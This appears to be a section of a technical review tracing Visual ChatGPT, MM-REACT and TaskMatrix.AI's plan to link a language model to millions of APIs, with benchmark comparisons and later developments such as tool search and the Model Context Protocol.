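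The premise about new kinds of input has held up better. Within two months, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the same design to speech, music and other sounds in *AudioGPT*, keeping the name "prompt manager". They argued that training from scratch would be wasteful when good audio models already existed. Later in 2023 OpenAI, which had the money to train almost any model, gave ChatGPT the ability to generate images by connecting it to a separate model, DALL·E 3, as *Painting With Text, Voice, and Images* describes. To add a tool, someone still has to write a description that distinguishes it from all the others, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge takes time and expertise. The descriptions also have to fit in the prompt, which becomes a serious problem for TaskMatrix.AI.

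The premise about text is the weakest. Of Visual ChatGPT's 22 tools, only the captioner and the question-answering tool return words about a picture. The other 20 return a filename. A filename is often enough for editing, since the language model can pass a photo to a cartoon filter without any information about its contents. But answers to questions about a picture depend on what the two text tools return. The language model can send follow-up questions to the question-answering tool, but if the caption of a vase leaves out a crack, nothing in the caption would prompt a question about it.

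*MM-REACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), from another Microsoft group in the same month, is the most favourable test of this premise. Like Visual ChatGPT, it represents images by file paths and calls tools through a language model, but it concentrates on understanding images rather than generating them. It has tools for reading printed text, recognising celebrities and parsing receipts. It also records each object's position as text, giving the object's name and the coordinates of two corners of a box around it. In some cases, the language model could use the coordinates to work out which object was on the left.

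Unlike the language model in Visual ChatGPT, GPT-4 could read images directly. Willison (2023) quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-4 accepted images and text but produced only text. It could therefore replace Visual ChatGPT's captioner but not its image generators. *MM-Vet* compares GPT-4 with image input against MM-REACT with GPT-4 as its language model. The scores are percentages.

| Ability tested | MM-REACT with GPT-4 | GPT-4 with image input |
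|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 33.1 | 67.5 |
| Knowledge | 29.0 | 56.2 |
| Spatial relations | 56.8 | 69.4 |
| Reading text in images | 65.7 | 68.3 |
| Arithmetic | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| All questions | 44.6 | 67.7 |

When the important part of a picture is already text, converting the picture to text loses very little information. MM-REACT had the top score on arithmetic, where it had a dedicated tool, but it scored less than half as much on recognition. Better captioning tools might have narrowed this gap, so the lost information may not explain all of it. But the pattern fits that explanation well, and Yang and colleagues had themselves warned that words might not be the best way to pass on visual information. Visual ChatGPT had no tool for reading text, so it would probably have done worse than MM-REACT.

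### Tools for models that can see

Image tools remain useful even for natively multimodal models. In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) connected recent models to nine tools, including object detection, depth estimation, web search and a coding assistant. The tools raised the average score of GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, from 60.3 to 70.2 across 22 benchmarks. Its score rose from 10.6 to 36.0 on a test of locating every object of a given kind, but only from an already high 93.7 to 97.4 on a test of finding small details. Some of the overall gain comes from web search, which adds knowledge rather than improving the model's vision.

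Their system solves Visual ChatGPT's main problem by returning results as pictures. When the model calls a tool to find every cabinet in a photo, the tool returns the photo with the cabinets marked, along with a short description and coordinates. The system keeps the exact outlines in memory under a name, much like Visual ChatGPT's chained filenames, so a later tool can use them to measure how far away each cabinet is.

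Badly connected tools can lower a model's performance. In the same tests, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 34.2 alone, 31.8 with an existing tool framework called OctoTools and 30.5 with another called Visual Sketchpad. Zhou and colleagues' system raised its score to 45.4. Choosing the right tool is part of the difficulty. *VisualToolAgent (VisTA)* (2025) reports that the best single tool raised a model's accuracy on chart questions only from 76.4% to 78.3%, while the right choice for each question could have raised it to 88%. The 88% figure is a slight overestimate, because it counts a question as solved if any of the nine tools led to the right answer, even by luck.

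*ATP-Bench* (2026) tests how well multimodal models call tools for generating images, editing images, searching and writing code. Gemini 3 Pro consistently called all four kinds of tool successfully, while Qwen3-VL-Plus often failed when calling the editing and code tools. In ChatGPT's release notes, OpenAI (2026) describes a feature that turns a user's sketch and written description into an image, as one of Visual ChatGPT's 22 functions did.

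The evidence therefore suggests that tools work better when added to a model that accepts images than when they interpret images for a model that accepts only text. Duan's group had no model that accepted images in March 2023, so relying on tools was a sensible choice.

### Was Visual ChatGPT an agent?

Visual ChatGPT was an agent by the definition given earlier. The language model chose each action, received the result and decided whether to continue, and the programmers did not fix the order of the tools. The model could also react to some results, for instance by trying another tool name when the first did not exist.

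Visual ChatGPT was a limited agent because most tool results gave the language model very little information. When a tool returned a caption or an answer, the model's next action could depend on what was in the picture. The other 20 tools indicated only that a new file existed, so the model could not detect a bad image and try again. Wu and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed a module to check whether the results matched the user's intentions, although this would make replies slower.

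### Reception and the code repository

Visual ChatGPT was immediately popular with programmers. Ten days after the paper's date, Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023) listed its code repository first, with 22,535 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. The next project, llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, had 9,646. Star History's *chenfei-wu/TaskMatrix* shows 34,100 stars in April 2026, so about two thirds of the total came in those first ten days. Stars measure interest rather than use, and these early ones came before most people could have tested the system properly.

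Researchers also took up the design. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), a survey, treats connecting tools to a language model as a separate approach, though its case study is MM-REACT rather than Visual ChatGPT. AudioGPT is the closest descendant. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) count 16 tasks in its conference version, from transcribing speech to generating a talking face. The original AudioGPT paper proposed having people rate how well the system followed requests and handled unusual ones, which would have been an advance on Visual ChatGPT's evaluation. But its experiments were a 12-round conversation and some shorter examples, which Huang and colleagues describe as mainly for demonstration.

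The group renamed the repository from visual-chatgpt to TaskMatrix and kept adding to it. According to Microsoft, it gained support for Chinese and a better way of editing objects. GroundingDINO finds an object from its description, Segment Anything traces its outline, and Stable Diffusion redraws that area. The first two models were new to the system, and the group added them without retraining the language model, which is the expected advantage of connecting models.

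The group also added templates, which are fixed sequences of steps written by people. One template extends a picture to any size by repeatedly calling the captioning, question-answering and image-filling tools. Difficult tasks become more reliable because the language model only has to choose a template, not plan the steps.

Development then stopped. Ecosyste.ms dates the last code upload to January 2024 and lists 257 open issues in October 2024. The repository is now under Chenfei Wu's own account instead of Microsoft's. RepoPilot's *chenfei-wu/TaskMatrix* (2026) calls it stale and says it still relies on a 2023 version of OpenAI's software library.

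## TaskMatrix.AI: connecting a language model to millions of APIs

Visual ChatGPT's prompt described every tool. This works for 22 tools, but no prompt could hold descriptions of millions. TaskMatrix.AI would keep the descriptions in a searchable store and give the language model only the few that a request needs. Liang and colleagues call their work a position paper. It presents a plan and uses case studies to argue that the plan is feasible.

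### From request to action code

The system has four parts. A multimodal conversational foundation model (MCFM) handles the conversation with the user and writes code. An API platform stores documentation for every API, which developers can add, update or delete. An API selector searches the platform for relevant APIs, and an action executor runs the code and returns the results.

If a user asks for an illustrated essay, the MCFM first writes a solution outline, which is a plan in ordinary language. The steps might be to look up facts, write each part and make a picture for it. The user can change the outline before anything runs. The selector then uses it to find suitable APIs, such as a search engine and an image generator. The MCFM writes action code that calls them, and the executor runs it. If no API fits a step, or a step gives a poor result, the MCFM can revise the outline. It can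 skip the outline if the request is already detailed enough.

Liang and colleagues write the central step as

*A* = MCFM(*θ*, *P*, *I*, *C*)

where *A* is the action code, *θ* the model's parameters, *P* the API platform with its documentation, *I* the user's instruction and *C* the conversation so far. As written, the model receives the whole platform. In practice it could only receive the entries that the selector found, so the formula leaves out what is probably the hardest step.

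After the task, the user gives feedback *F*. A loss function *L*(*A*, *F*) measures how badly the code served the user, and there are two ways to reduce it:

min over *θ* of *L*(MCFM(*θ*, *P*, *I*, *C*), *F*)

min over *P* of *L*(MCFM(*θ*, *P*, *I*, *C*), *F*)

Changing *θ* means training the model, for which Liang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model learns to judge whether a task is complete, and the MCFM and selector then learn to produce results that it judges complete. Developers can change *P* by rewriting the documentation. If a model repeatedly fails to close files, the documentation may not mention closing them, and a developer can fix that by adding one sentence. As with LangChain's tool descriptions, this requires no access to the model's weights.

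### What the documentation contains

Liang and colleagues chose to teach the model to use APIs through written documentation with five fields, which they illustrated with the `open_local_file` command. They had also considered training the model on examples, as Toolformer did, but this ties it to a fixed set of APIs, and developers often change their APIs. Another option was to put examples in the prompt, but these take too much space when there are many APIs.

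| Field | Entry for opening a file |
|---|---|
| API name | `open_local_file` |
| Parameter list | The file's path and a mode, which is "r" for reading unless the caller chooses another; returns a file object or an error |
| API description | Opens the file, or raises an error if it cannot |
| Usage example (optional) | `f = open_local_file("example.txt", "w")` |
| Composition instructions (optional) | Open a file before reading or editing it, and close it afterwards with `close_local_file` |

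The composition instructions, the least familiar field, explain how to combine several commands, whereas an ordinary description covers one at a time. These instructions mattered most in the main case study.

### The PowerPoint case

In this study, ChatGPT served as the MCFM and operated PowerPoint. The presentation already had a slide listing Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. The user asked for a slide about each company, covering its founder, location, mission, products and subsidiaries. ChatGPT could not see the slides, so a program extracted their text and the position of each box and picture. The user had not repeated the company names, so ChatGPT took them from the extracted text.

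ChatGPT wrote five API calls for each company, or about 25 in total. The executor carried them out with keyboard shortcuts and mouse movements. Liang and colleagues then removed the composition instructions and gave ChatGPT the same request.

| Call | With composition instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `create_slide` | `create_slide` |
| 2 | `select_title` | `insert_text`, company name |
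| 3 | `insert_text`, company name | `select_title` |
| 4 | `select_content` | `insert_text`, company details |
| 5 | `insert_text`, company details | `select_content` |

Without the instructions, ChatGPT inserted text before selecting a box for it, so PowerPoint would put the founder, location and other details in the title box. ChatGPT also wrote the details as one long paragraph instead of separate lines. The order of calls varied when the researchers added irrelevant APIs to the prompt. The researchers report that ChatGPT always selected the box first when given the instructions, but they don't say how many trials they ran.

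The researchers next tested whether ChatGPT could write the missing composition instructions itself. They gave it the documentation without those instructions, the user's request, the wrong calls and a correct version from a user's demonstration, and asked what it could learn from the difference. ChatGPT produced five suggestions. Two of them, to select the right text box first and to format the text with line breaks, closely matched the researchers' own instructions. The other three applied only to this task, such as making a new slide for each company.

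This was an easy test, because the correct version showed exactly what to change. A real user is more likely to complain that the title looks wrong than to supply 25 correct calls. Someone also had to pick out the two useful suggestions, although Liang and colleagues propose automating this by testing each suggestion separately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later ran a more demanding version of this test. It had Claude improve tools for Slack, a workplace messaging service, and compared the improved tools with human-written ones on tasks held back for the comparison.

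### What was tested and what was only proposed

| Part of the plan | What happened in the PowerPoint case |
|---|---|
| A model that takes text, images, video and audio | ChatGPT, with slides converted to text |
| Solution outline | Skipped, because ChatGPT could write the code directly |
| Platform with millions of APIs | A short list of PowerPoint commands |
| API selector | Skipped, because the list was short |
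| Action executor | Built, using the mouse and keyboard |
| Learning from human feedback | Postponed for lack of user feedback |
| Feedback to API developers | One worked example |

Liang and colleagues had good reasons for leaving out the selector and the training, but this meant the study didn't test whether a model can find the right API among millions. It showed that ChatGPT could use a short list of well-documented commands, which Visual ChatGPT had already made fairly clear.

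The paper's other demonstrations include the illustrated essay, a smart home and a user who trains a personal chatbot on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Liang and colleagues write that they had implemented all of them. For Azure, however, they defined the APIs themselves from its documentation, to check whether the model chose the right ones and filled in the parameters correctly. This test gives little evidence of what happens when a real service returns an unexpected error.

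They also promised that an online system would follow soon, but it apparently never did. *TaskMatrix.AI by Microsoft*, an undated entry in the directory There's AI For That, describes the system as still in progress. Microsoft's page for the project's repository covers the image tools and templates, not a general API platform.

### Planning and specialised work

The argument for TaskMatrix.AI has four premises: language models can plan tasks but make mistakes in specialised work; existing software does such work well; documentation is enough to connect the models to this software; and a program can find the right API among millions.

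In 2023 there was little reason to doubt that existing software did some specialised work better than language models. Toolformer, for example, improved greatly when it could use a calculator. The TaskMatrix.AI paper gave less evidence that a language model could plan a task. The user in the PowerPoint demonstration specified what each slide should contain, and people wrote the plan for the picture-enlarging demonstration.

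Besides helping a model avoid mistakes, APIs let it act through other software. Even a model that calculates perfectly can't book a flight or change someone's slides without access to the relevant software. Better models therefore weaken the case for some tools, such as calculators, but not for TaskMatrix.AI's general approach.

### Is documentation enough?

Later evidence suggests that documentation can be enough if it contains more than a formal definition. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a command that creates a support ticket. Its definition specifies that the due date is text, but not whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", or which tickets need contact details. Adding sample calls to the definitions raised accuracy from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's internal tests of complicated parameters.

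This supports including the two fields that Liang and colleagues made optional, composition instructions and examples. They preferred instructions because one sentence can cover many combinations. Instructions are probably better for explaining the order of calls, as in PowerPoint, but an example shows a date format better. Either way, someone has to write down the conventions, so connecting an API takes more work than copying its existing definition.

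### Can selection scale?

The documentation for each tool in one large collection averages about 175 tokens. At that length, descriptions of a million APIs would take 175 million tokens, so a search program has to choose before the model does. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, tested such programs on this collection, which has 43,215 tools and 7,615 requests. They scored the top ten results with a measure called nDCG@10. If *r*ᵢ is 1 when the tool at rank *i* is one of those needed and 0 otherwise, then

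DCG = Σᵢ *r*ᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1), for *i* from 1 to 10

and nDCG is this sum divided by its highest possible value, here multiplied by 100. When a request needs only one tool, ranking it first scores 100, ranking it third scores 50 and leaving it out of the top ten scores 0.

The best embedding model, which compares requests and documentation by meaning, scored 33.8. Its top ten results included every needed tool for only 32% of requests. The task is difficult partly because requests and documentation share very few words. For example, someone who wants to know whether to take an umbrella may never mention a weather forecast.

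Adding an instruction that described the kind of tool needed improved results considerably. The best system then scored 47.5 and found every necessary tool for 49% of requests. TaskMatrix.AI's solution outline would serve a similar purpose by expanding a brief request into a fuller description. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote these instructions to fit the correct tools. A model outlining a solution to a new request would not know the correct tools in advance, so 47.5 is probably too high an estimate.

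The test is also harsh because Shi and colleagues merged more than 30 datasets but count a tool as correct only if the request's original dataset names it, even when another would work as well. Their test of complete tasks partly avoids this problem. GPT-3.5 completed 50.6% of one set of tasks with tools that a search program had found, 11.4 percentage points less than with tools that people had selected. Training the search programs on more than 200,000 examples recovered much of the lost performance, so poor selection is partly due to a lack of training.

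Selection matters even when all the descriptions fit in the prompt. Anthropic's developer guide *Tool search* warns that models choose tools less accurately when more than 30 to 50 are loaded. In November 2025 Anthropic released a search tool that lets Claude look up additional tools as it needs them. In Anthropic's internal tests with large collections, this raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. These results are good evidence for the idea behind the API selector, though Anthropic describes the feature as serving hundreds or thousands of tools, not millions.

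Other tests use more tools, but still far fewer than a million. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) has 188 tools. A separate test, MCPAgentBench, draws on 20,000 and includes irrelevant ones in the prompt to distract the model. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) concludes mainly that selecting tools efficiently is difficult. *ToolWeaver* (2026) uses 46,985 APIs. Searching thousands of tools is now practical, though errors still occur, but the "millions" in TaskMatrix.AI's title remain untested.

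### HuggingGPT and ChatGPT Plugins

Two other projects from March 2023 chose from far fewer tools. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) connected ChatGPT to AI models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Some of the researchers were also at Microsoft Research Asia. ChatGPT first writes a list of tasks and marks which ones depend on others. To draw a girl reading a book in the pose from a photo, for example, it lists pose detection and then image generation based on that pose.

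For each task, HuggingGPT keeps only models of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads and lists the top few in the prompt, from which ChatGPT chooses one. This takes little computation and doesn't require comparing model descriptions with the request, because Hugging Face has already sorted its models by task. But a specialised model with few downloads can be left out of the prompt even if it would be the best choice. Shen and colleagues claim only that downloads reflect quality to some extent. The method also wouldn't transfer easily to TaskMatrix.AI, since APIs for flights, slides and air conditioners have no shared list of task types.

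HuggingGPT had a public demonstration running on Hugging Face by 6 April 2023, according to its code page, *JARVIS* (2023).

ChatGPT Plugins connected OpenAI's chatbot to current information, calculations and other companies' services. Users chose which plugins to turn on, so they did most of the selection that TaskMatrix.AI would have automated. ChatGPT then decided when to call the plugins they had chosen.

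### The Model Context Protocol

Today, the closest thing to the proposed API platform is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) describes it as a standard interface, introduced by Anthropic in November 2024, that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. A developer runs a program called a server, which lists its tools and how to call them. Any application that supports MCP can then use those tools, whichever language model it runs on.

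Each design uses a single documentation format and lets developers add tools without retraining a model. The main difference is that TaskMatrix.AI would have had a central platform, with its own selector and a way to send feedback to developers, while MCP only standardizes connections. Developers run MCP servers wherever they like, separate directories list them, and each application needs its own way to select tools. Usually a user or developer first connects a few servers and the model chooses among their tools, sometimes with the help of search, so it doesn't have to search millions of APIs, a problem that MCP leaves unsolved.

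Bild pointed out early on, in *An AI That's Well-Connected*, that people would have to fill and maintain TaskMatrix.AI's platform by hand, and that it would gain few abilities unless many developers took part. He was right to worry about TaskMatrix.AI, but developers were willing to do this work for MCP, a standard that applications actually used. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) counts more than 8,000 open-source MCP servers in a single directory.

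Action code also has a modern counterpart in Anthropic's Claude, which can write a program that calls several tools instead of requesting them one at a time and reading every result. In one example, the program checks the expenses of 20 employees and returns only the names of those over budget. This method reduced average token use by 37% on complex research tasks.

These resemblances are not evidence of influence. ChatGPT Plugins and LangChain had already spread the basic idea in 2023, and anyone who connects a model to many tools soon needs a common format and a way to search them.

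### Security requirements

Liang and colleagues set two requirements for a system that can change things in the world. It must follow the user's instructions without doing anything the user doesn't intend, and it must keep data private, with secure transmission and authorised access. They list both as open challenges and report no tests of either.

The smart-home demonstration shows why the requirement about intent is harder to meet than it sounds. The user has set a rule that the car's air conditioner should start if the temperature is below 5°C and the user is about to leave. The model correctly schedules it for 7:50, ten minutes before departure. The user has specified exactly when the model may act, but most requests leave such limits unstated, and checking that the code runs correctly would not detect an action the user never wanted.

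Readable action code helps because users can inspect it before it runs, but few will check 25 calls for every request. Limiting the model to a short list of commands is more dependable, but it conflicts with TaskMatrix.AI's aim of connecting as many APIs as possible. Each new API gives the model another way to do something the user didn't intend, and may give another company access to private data.

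### Reception

Press coverage sometimes treated the plan as a finished system. Synced's *Meet TaskMatrix.AI* (2023) reported that the team had applied reinforcement learning from human feedback and that this had led to faster learning and better performance. Liang and colleagues had postponed that training and had only predicted its benefits.

The journal *Intelligent Computing* later published the paper. Awesome LLM Papers, an online index, lists 76 citations for it. Stars on the TaskMatrix repository are a poor measure of interest in the plan, because the repository was originally created for Visual ChatGPT.
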